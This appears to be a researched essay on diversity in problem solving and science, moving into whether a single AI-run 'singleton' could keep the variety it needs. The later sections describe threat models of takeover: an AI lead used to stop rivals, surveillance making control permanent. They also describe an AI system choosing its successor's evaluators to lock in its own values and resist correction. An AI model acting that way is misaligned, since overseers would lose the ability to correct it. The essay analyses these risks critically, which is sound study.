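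Separating the pairs did not guarantee variety. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs took the same path, so they had nothing to combine. That is the number expected if each pair had picked a path at random.

The experiment is strong evidence that early copying can prevent later discoveries, because Derex and Boyd assigned players to the two conditions at random. But they designed the task to require two paths, so the result does not show how often real technologies have this structure. Players could also learn a new mixture instantly, whereas a small, isolated community may lose a difficult skill when the few people who know it die. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of contact to be best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) later reported in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate levels of separation allowed the most culture to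 accumulate.

### Hong and Page's theorem

The studies of networks mostly vary how quickly people share what they find. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page asked instead whether a group should consist of the best problem solvers or of varied ones. In their model, every solution has a value that all the solvers agree on, and one solution is best. Each solver improves a solution until it gets stuck, then passes it to another. Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

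- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Under these conditions, if the pool of solvers is large enough, a sufficiently large group picked at random will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. This is because a very large pool contains many copies of the best solver, so the top group consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places. When the random group reaches a solution short of the best, someone in the group can improve it.

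In the row of nine designs, for example, one solver compares neighboring designs and another compares only designs four places apart. Over the nine starting points, the first reaches an average final fitness of 7.33 and the second 7.11. Two copies of the first solver still average 7.33. But a pair with one of each always reaches design 8, which has a fitness of 9, because the second solver can jump from design 3 to design 7.

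The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little content. Its assumptions guarantee that a large enough random group will contain every kind of solver needed, including the best one. The theorem therefore compares many copies of the best solver with a group that contains that solver and others who can help whenever it gets stuck. She also found that the original statement needed an extra condition to be true.

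Hong and Page had also run simulations with groups of ten, which were too small to contain every kind of solver. The random groups averaged about 94.5 out of 100, and the groups of top performers about 92.6. Thompson attributed this to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result, and that random selection is only one way to get a diverse group.

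However, the simulated problems were unusual because each solution had a random value, unrelated to those of its neighbours, so a solver that did well on one problem had little advantage on the next. Also in 2019, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that on smoother landscapes, where ability carried over better between problems, groups of top performers could do better than random groups. Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show that diversity usually matters more than ability. The theorem does show that another solver is useful when it can make progress where the rest of the group is stuck.

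One kind of diversity may also make another less valuable. Huang's *Landscapes and Bandits* combines features of Zollman's model and Hong and Page's. In the combined model, demographic diversity helped most when group members approached problems in similar ways.

### AI and the range of science

March suggested in 1991 that computers often make decisions more reliable without making them much better on average. This helps an organisation avoid coming last among many competitors, but can reduce its chance of coming first. AI may have a similar effect on science if it helps individual researchers while drawing them towards the same problems.

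The largest study of this possibility is by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify those that had used AI, which came to 0.75% of the total. Compared with researchers and papers that did not use AI, they found:

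| Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher each year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher each year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time for a junior scientist to lead a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Range of topics | 4.63% smaller |
| Citations between papers that cite the same earlier work | 22% fewer |

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper's text into a point in a space where similar papers are close together. They repeatedly picked 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, and measured how far the most distant paper in each set was from the set's centre. The 4.63% is therefore a difference in distance, not the share of topics that scientists abandoned. The range was smaller for AI papers in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

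The study is only weak evidence that adopting AI makes individual scientists more successful, because productive scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely to adopt it. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The evidence that AI narrows science as a whole is weaker still. Papers that use any one method, such as electron microscopy, might cover less ground than all other papers combined. AI papers were also a very small share of the total, so they could be narrow without making science much narrower. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, so if it became common, it could pull researchers away from other questions. But their study does not measure whether a narrower range leads to fewer discoveries, and it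 mainly covers the years before large language models.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause, though only for small tasks. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser randomly gave some of about 300 writers access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people had brainstormed with or without ChatGPT, and found that the ideas of those who used it were usually less varied as a group. In a task to invent a toy, nine people who used ChatGPT separately chose the same name. This fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues in *Artificial Hivemind* that models tend to repeat themselves and each other. Neither study followed people through a long search, so they show a loss of variety but not that it slowed later progress.

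### When a group benefits from diversity

Diversity is most useful when a problem is hard enough that a uniform group settles on a poor answer. If plentiful data or a series of small improvements leads everyone to the right answer, keeping people apart only delays them. The benefit also takes time to appear. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups led at first, so a shorter experiment would have favoured them.

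A group must also be able to recognise a good solution when one of its members finds it. Suppose each of five people independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, but if the group picks one of the five answers at random, its chance of picking a correct one is still 30%. Hong and Page avoid this difficulty by assuming that all solvers agree on the value of every solution. Mathematicians can often check a proof much faster than they could find one, but a new drug may need years of trials. Until the results arrive, a company has to pay for several candidates without knowing which will work.

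## Can one system keep the diversity it needs?

A drug company that develops several candidates at once keeps some variety inside one organisation. It also has rivals, which may succeed with a drug it rejected. A singleton would have no rivals, so any diversity it needed to keep improving would have to come from within.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order in which one agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A singleton need not be a single mind and could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

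Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Social organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and he expected this to continue. Surveillance could make central control easier, and an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up. People might also want a singleton to prevent arms races, especially after a catastrophe. The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons, because political units have also split. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

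A decisive lead requires very fast improvement. If the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubles every six months, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Millidge leans towards the slower case because training a successor now takes months.

He also describes a gradual route, in which independent AI systems hand over more and more of their thinking to shared networks until the whole behaves like one agent. If a singleton is permanent once it forms, even a small chance of one forming can add up over time. A constant 1% chance per century becomes 63% over 100 centuries, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves each century, the total stays below 2%.

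### What one mind would have to reproduce

The internalisation gap affects both whether a singleton would form and how well it would do afterwards. Suppose that many independent minds make discoveries worth 100 a year, while a single system with the same resources makes discoveries worth 90, so the gap is 10. If unified control saves 15 by preventing conflict, the single system still does better overall. Once it has no rivals, however, it could survive with a much larger gap, because nobody could overtake it even though it would improve more slowly.

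In 2026 Millidge assumed that better communication and better methods of aligning AI systems' goals would end the internal conflicts that limit large organisations today. Independent minds would then still have two advantages, local information and exploration. He expects the advantage of local information to shrink, because a system with enough bandwidth and computing power could gather much of the knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could collect in time.

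Exploration is harder, though its simplest form is easy to reproduce. Mutations are mostly small, independent changes, which a singleton could simulate with random numbers.

Entrepreneurs and scientists can each pursue one idea for years, which can take them much further than changing direction at random. A random walk of 10,000 steps typically ends about 100 steps from its start, while a walk in a constant direction ends 10,000 steps away. To explore this way, a singleton would have to let some of its parts develop separately and later merge what they had learned. Merging too often would make the parts all think alike, but leaving them alone for too long might cause the singleton to break apart.

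Millidge considers independent judgement the deepest problem. The parts of a singleton might try different ideas, but if they all consulted the same judge, they would abandon the same ones. Suppose a good idea looks so unpromising that any one judge has a 70% chance of rejecting it. The chance that ten independent judges would all reject it is about 3%, but if ten parts share one judge, the chance that they all abandon it is still 70%.

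### When several judges are better

Independent judges also let more bad ideas through. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, where several people can each approve projects on their own. Polyarchies accept more of both the good projects and the bad ones.

With two judges, polyarchy and hierarchy differ only when one judge approves a project and the other rejects it. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) shows that polyarchy, which accepts these disputed projects, is better if they are worth accepting on average. Suppose that 10% of projects are good, and that each judge approves 30% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The judges then disagree on 42% of good projects (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 18% of bad ones (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If a good project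 gains 20 and a bad one loses 1, accepting the disputed projects adds 0.1 × 0.42 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.18 × 1, or about 0.68 per project considered. If a good project gains only 3, accepting them loses about 0.04, so hierarchy is better. Exploration often resembles the first case, since one great success can outweigh many failures.

A singleton could copy the polyarchy's rule and fund any idea that at least one of its evaluators approved. But the rule would not help if the evaluators were identical and had the same information, because they would never disagree. Millidge therefore suggests that a singleton would need evaluators with different standards and would sometimes have to try ideas it believed were bad.

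The advantage of central control in exploration is that it can avoid duplicated work. Suppose 100 explorers are searching 100 paths, one of which leads to the answer. If each explorer picks a path at random, the chance that at least one finds the answer is 63%, because many will pick the same paths. A coordinator that assigns one explorer to each path is certain to find it. But if the coordinator has wrongly ruled out 40 of the paths, its chance falls to 60%, slightly worse than with no coordination.

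Millidge leans towards thinking that a singleton could close the gap, mainly because engineered systems have often outperformed natural ones, but he reaches no firm conclusion. That reason is not decisive, because better technology would also help independent minds explore. He also wonders whether a singleton with truly independent evaluators would start to resemble a decentralised system. If it did, it would have closed the gap by becoming less unified.

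### AlphaStar's league

Millidge's best example of exploration inside one system is AlphaStar, an AI that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. No strategy in the game beats all the others, so an AI that trains only against itself can cycle through the same few, learning strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, then B again to beat C.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this with a league of agents that trained against one another. It had three kinds:

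- Main agents trained against themselves and earlier players in the league, especially those that they found hard to beat. They were the agents that DeepMind wanted to make strong.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, even if their own strategies would lose to other opponents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The system regularly saved frozen copies of these agents, so old strategies stayed available as opponents, much as an archive keeps old coding agents. It also periodically reset the exploiters to a version that imitated human players, which encouraged them to find new strategies. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 players, and its final main agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

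To see what each kind of agent contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues on one map with one type of army. They rated the main agents and also measured how well each league as a whole resisted exploitation:

| League | Main agents' rating | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |
| No league exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |

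By the standard formula for such ratings, a 284-point gap means main agents from the full league would win about 84% of games against those trained without exploiters. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found that exploiters with explicit goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. One developer can therefore build a system whose parts usefully oppose one another.

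However, much of AlphaStar's variety came from outside the system. Its agents first learned from 971,000 games between people, and Vinyals and colleagues considered human data critical to good performance. In another small test, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149. Agents that used human games only as a starting point reached 1,020. Keeping the agents close to human play throughout training, and rewarding them for following strategies sampled from human games, raised this to 1,540, a larger gain than that from both kinds of exploiter. A singleton could learn from records of independent minds in the same way, but the records would stop growing once those minds were gone.

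AlphaStar's agents also could not influence how they were evaluated. The rules of the game determined the winner, so a main agent could not discount an exploiter's strategy that beat it.

### Separate populations and start-ups

Evolutionary search programs often divide their designs into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) describes a proof that, on one problem, islands that exchanged members found the best design in polynomial time, while a single mixed population and completely isolated islands both needed exponential time. For a problem of size 100, a polynomial such as 100³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The researchers constructed the problem to require alternating periods of isolation and contact, so the proof shows that a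 program can benefit from keeping its populations partly separate, but not how often it will.

These programs also have an outside check, because the problem determines each design's score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes another system with such a check, FunSearch, which pairs a language model that proposes programs with a separate evaluator that tests them. FunSearch improved on the best known results for some important problems. A singleton could use this kind of check wherever mathematics or a physical experiment settles the matter, because the result wouldn't depend on the singleton's own judgment.

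Millidge notes that companies that try to house start-ups rarely do as well as the outside economy, partly because a successful start-up may take business from its parent. The founders also want a large share of the profits, which the parent is reluctant to give up. He thinks well-aligned AI systems would not have these conflicts of interest. They would still face another problem he mentions. Many good ideas look bad for years, so a start-up needs some protection from its parent's judgement.

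When a company makes a bad decision, its rivals can correct the mistake. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but Kodak was slow to move away from film, and rivals helped to make digital photography standard. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. If a singleton had made the same decision, no rival could have sold the cameras, and it might have seen only that film was doing well. A singleton would lack the check that competition provides, which matters most for decisions that no experiment can settle quickly, such as which research to fund or how to run an economy.

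### The case for many independent actors

Naam prefers what he calls a plural future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI models from many sources. He argues that safety in a singleton depends on a few people designing one system extremely well, while safety in a plural world comes from checks and balances, which he believes have a much better historical record. He attributes some of the worst catastrophes of the last century to concentrated power, and thinks those who favour a singleton must show why AI is different.

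History offers evidence about concentrated power, but it can only suggest how a singleton would behave, because every state has had rivals. Bostrom, who sees advantages in a singleton, explains why having no rivals might make things worse: "All the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, adopt their technology, copy their reforms or be overtaken by other states, but a singleton would have no neighbours.

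Mistakes can also persist when decision-makers choose their successors. Sah and Stiglitz modelled this in *The Quality of Managers*. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* summarises their result: centralised systems are more likely to end up with only good managers or only bad ones, while decentralised systems usually have a mixture. Suppose a good manager picks a good successor 90% of the time and a bad manager does so 30% of the time. In the long run, 75% of managers are good under either arrangement. If 100 managers each choose their own successor, about 75 are good at any one time. If one manager runs everything, everything is well run three-quarters of the time and badly run the rest. A self-improving AI system that selects the evaluators of its successors is in the single manager's position.

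Distance would eventually limit central control. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune from the Sun and more than four years to reach the nearest other star. Empires in the age of sail coped with delays of several months, so Millidge expects a singleton to have little trouble controlling the solar system. But a colony 1,000 light years away would have to wait 2,000 years for an answer to a question. Because the universe is expanding, some regions will eventually be unable to exchange signals at all.

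Independence at such distances does not guarantee different designs. If the colony's founders were perfect copies of their makers, with perfectly stable goals, they might still judge ideas the same way after losing contact. Their experiences would differ, though, so they might discover different things.

### What independence costs

Critics of a plural future point out that independent actors can fight. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster also grows with their number. Suppose each of ten powers has a 10% chance of adopting ruinous policies. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, compared with 10% for a single power. But the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. The number of powers therefore matters less than whether attack or defence is easier. Having many powers is much safer than having one if the others can contain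 a power that fails, but much more dangerous if that power can destroy the rest.

Competition can be wasteful even without war. Arms races use up resources on both sides. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival colonists consume the resources of space in a race to claim them. Independent researchers also repeat one another's failures, as in the example of the 100 paths.

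The most serious objection is that competition may gradually remove every trait that does not help a system compete. Suppose one group of AI systems puts all its resources into growth and expands by 10% a year, while another spends some on helping people and expands by 9%. If they start at the same size, the first group is about 9,000 times larger after 1,000 years. Both groups survive, but the first has almost all the influence. The second group could gain an advantage as it becomes rarer, or allies could protect it, but neither is certain.

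A plural world may therefore lose its diversity in a different way. Bostrom notes that a singleton could prevent this loss by changing what selection rewards, and that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. It would have to value diversity and keep valuing it.

### How many people should hold power?

Besides competition, AI might also reduce diversity of values by concentrating power in a few hands. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in its 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity* that about 10,000 to 1 million powerholders would give the best chance of a future close to the best possible one. This assumes that the powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from today's population.

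The main model assumes that a correct set of values exists, meaning those the essay's author would endorse on reflection, and that twice the resources can produce twice the value. It has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use the resources of space according to the correct values. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers", who are much more common, care mainly about nearby galaxies and will give up the rest for little in return. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of the resources they split with the rivals.

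If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value with N powerholders is half the chance that at least one of either type is present, or ½ × [1 − 0.9998ᴺ]. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The formula gives these results, as a share of the best possible future:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers are 1 in 100 million | Destroyers are 1 in 100,000 |
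|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

So the best number depends heavily on a danger whose size nobody knows. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, and considers it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage. Its estimate of the share of bodhisattvas is also uncertain, ranging from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. At the high end, ten powerholders would have a 94% chance of including at least one bodhisattva. At the low end, even 100,000 would probably include none.

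Two further arguments favour having more powerholders. First, people with different private goals may agree to fund something that they all value a little. If each values a unit spent on the shared cause at a thousandth of a unit spent on a private goal, the agreement benefits them only if at least 1,000 people take part. Second, powerholders may reason better about values when equals can contradict them. Most of that benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100, though it may take up to 10,000 to include someone who will champion a rare view with important insights.

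The model is more convincing about the danger of very small groups than about any particular optimal size. Most of the benefits it counts are close to zero with one powerholder, and a group that seizes power together would probably be less varied than a random sample. A hundred colleagues from one AI company might have no more moral diversity than a handful of strangers. Even a million people would be only about 1 in 8,000 of those alive today, and Forethought says fairness and legitimacy are reasons to share power more widely than the model's results imply.

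### Fixing values too early

A mistaken value is harder to correct than a mistaken strategy because it also affects how people judge results. In AlphaStar, a strategy could be identified as bad because the agents using it lost. A government that sees nothing wrong with slavery may count the output of its plantations as a success, and no experiment will correct that judgment.

Correction usually starts with people who judge by different standards. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, presented a petition against slavery to their fellow Quakers, who declined to act on it. Pennsylvania's Quakers did not ban their members from owning slaves until 1776. If a singleton had formed in 1688 with the values of that era's governments, it might have treated this dissent as an error to train out of the next generation. As in March's organisation, nobody would be left to correct a false belief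 once everyone shared it.

Recursive improvement could lock in values more firmly than any government has. An AI system that helps train its successor can pass on both its values and the tests that decide whether the successor is acceptable. A successor with better values might then fail those tests because it disagreed. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and control over minds could make a singleton permanently stable. If so, an early mistake could last as long as the singleton did.

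Disagreement keeps alternatives available while people are still learning, though it does not guarantee that they will find better values, and they may abandon good ones. A singleton could also keep alternatives available if people who rejected its standards could live by their own, argue publicly and replace those in charge. A democratic world republic might allow this if its officials could not control what voters learned or cancel elections. A machine that chose its own evaluators would have to hand that choice to someone whose judgement it could not alter.
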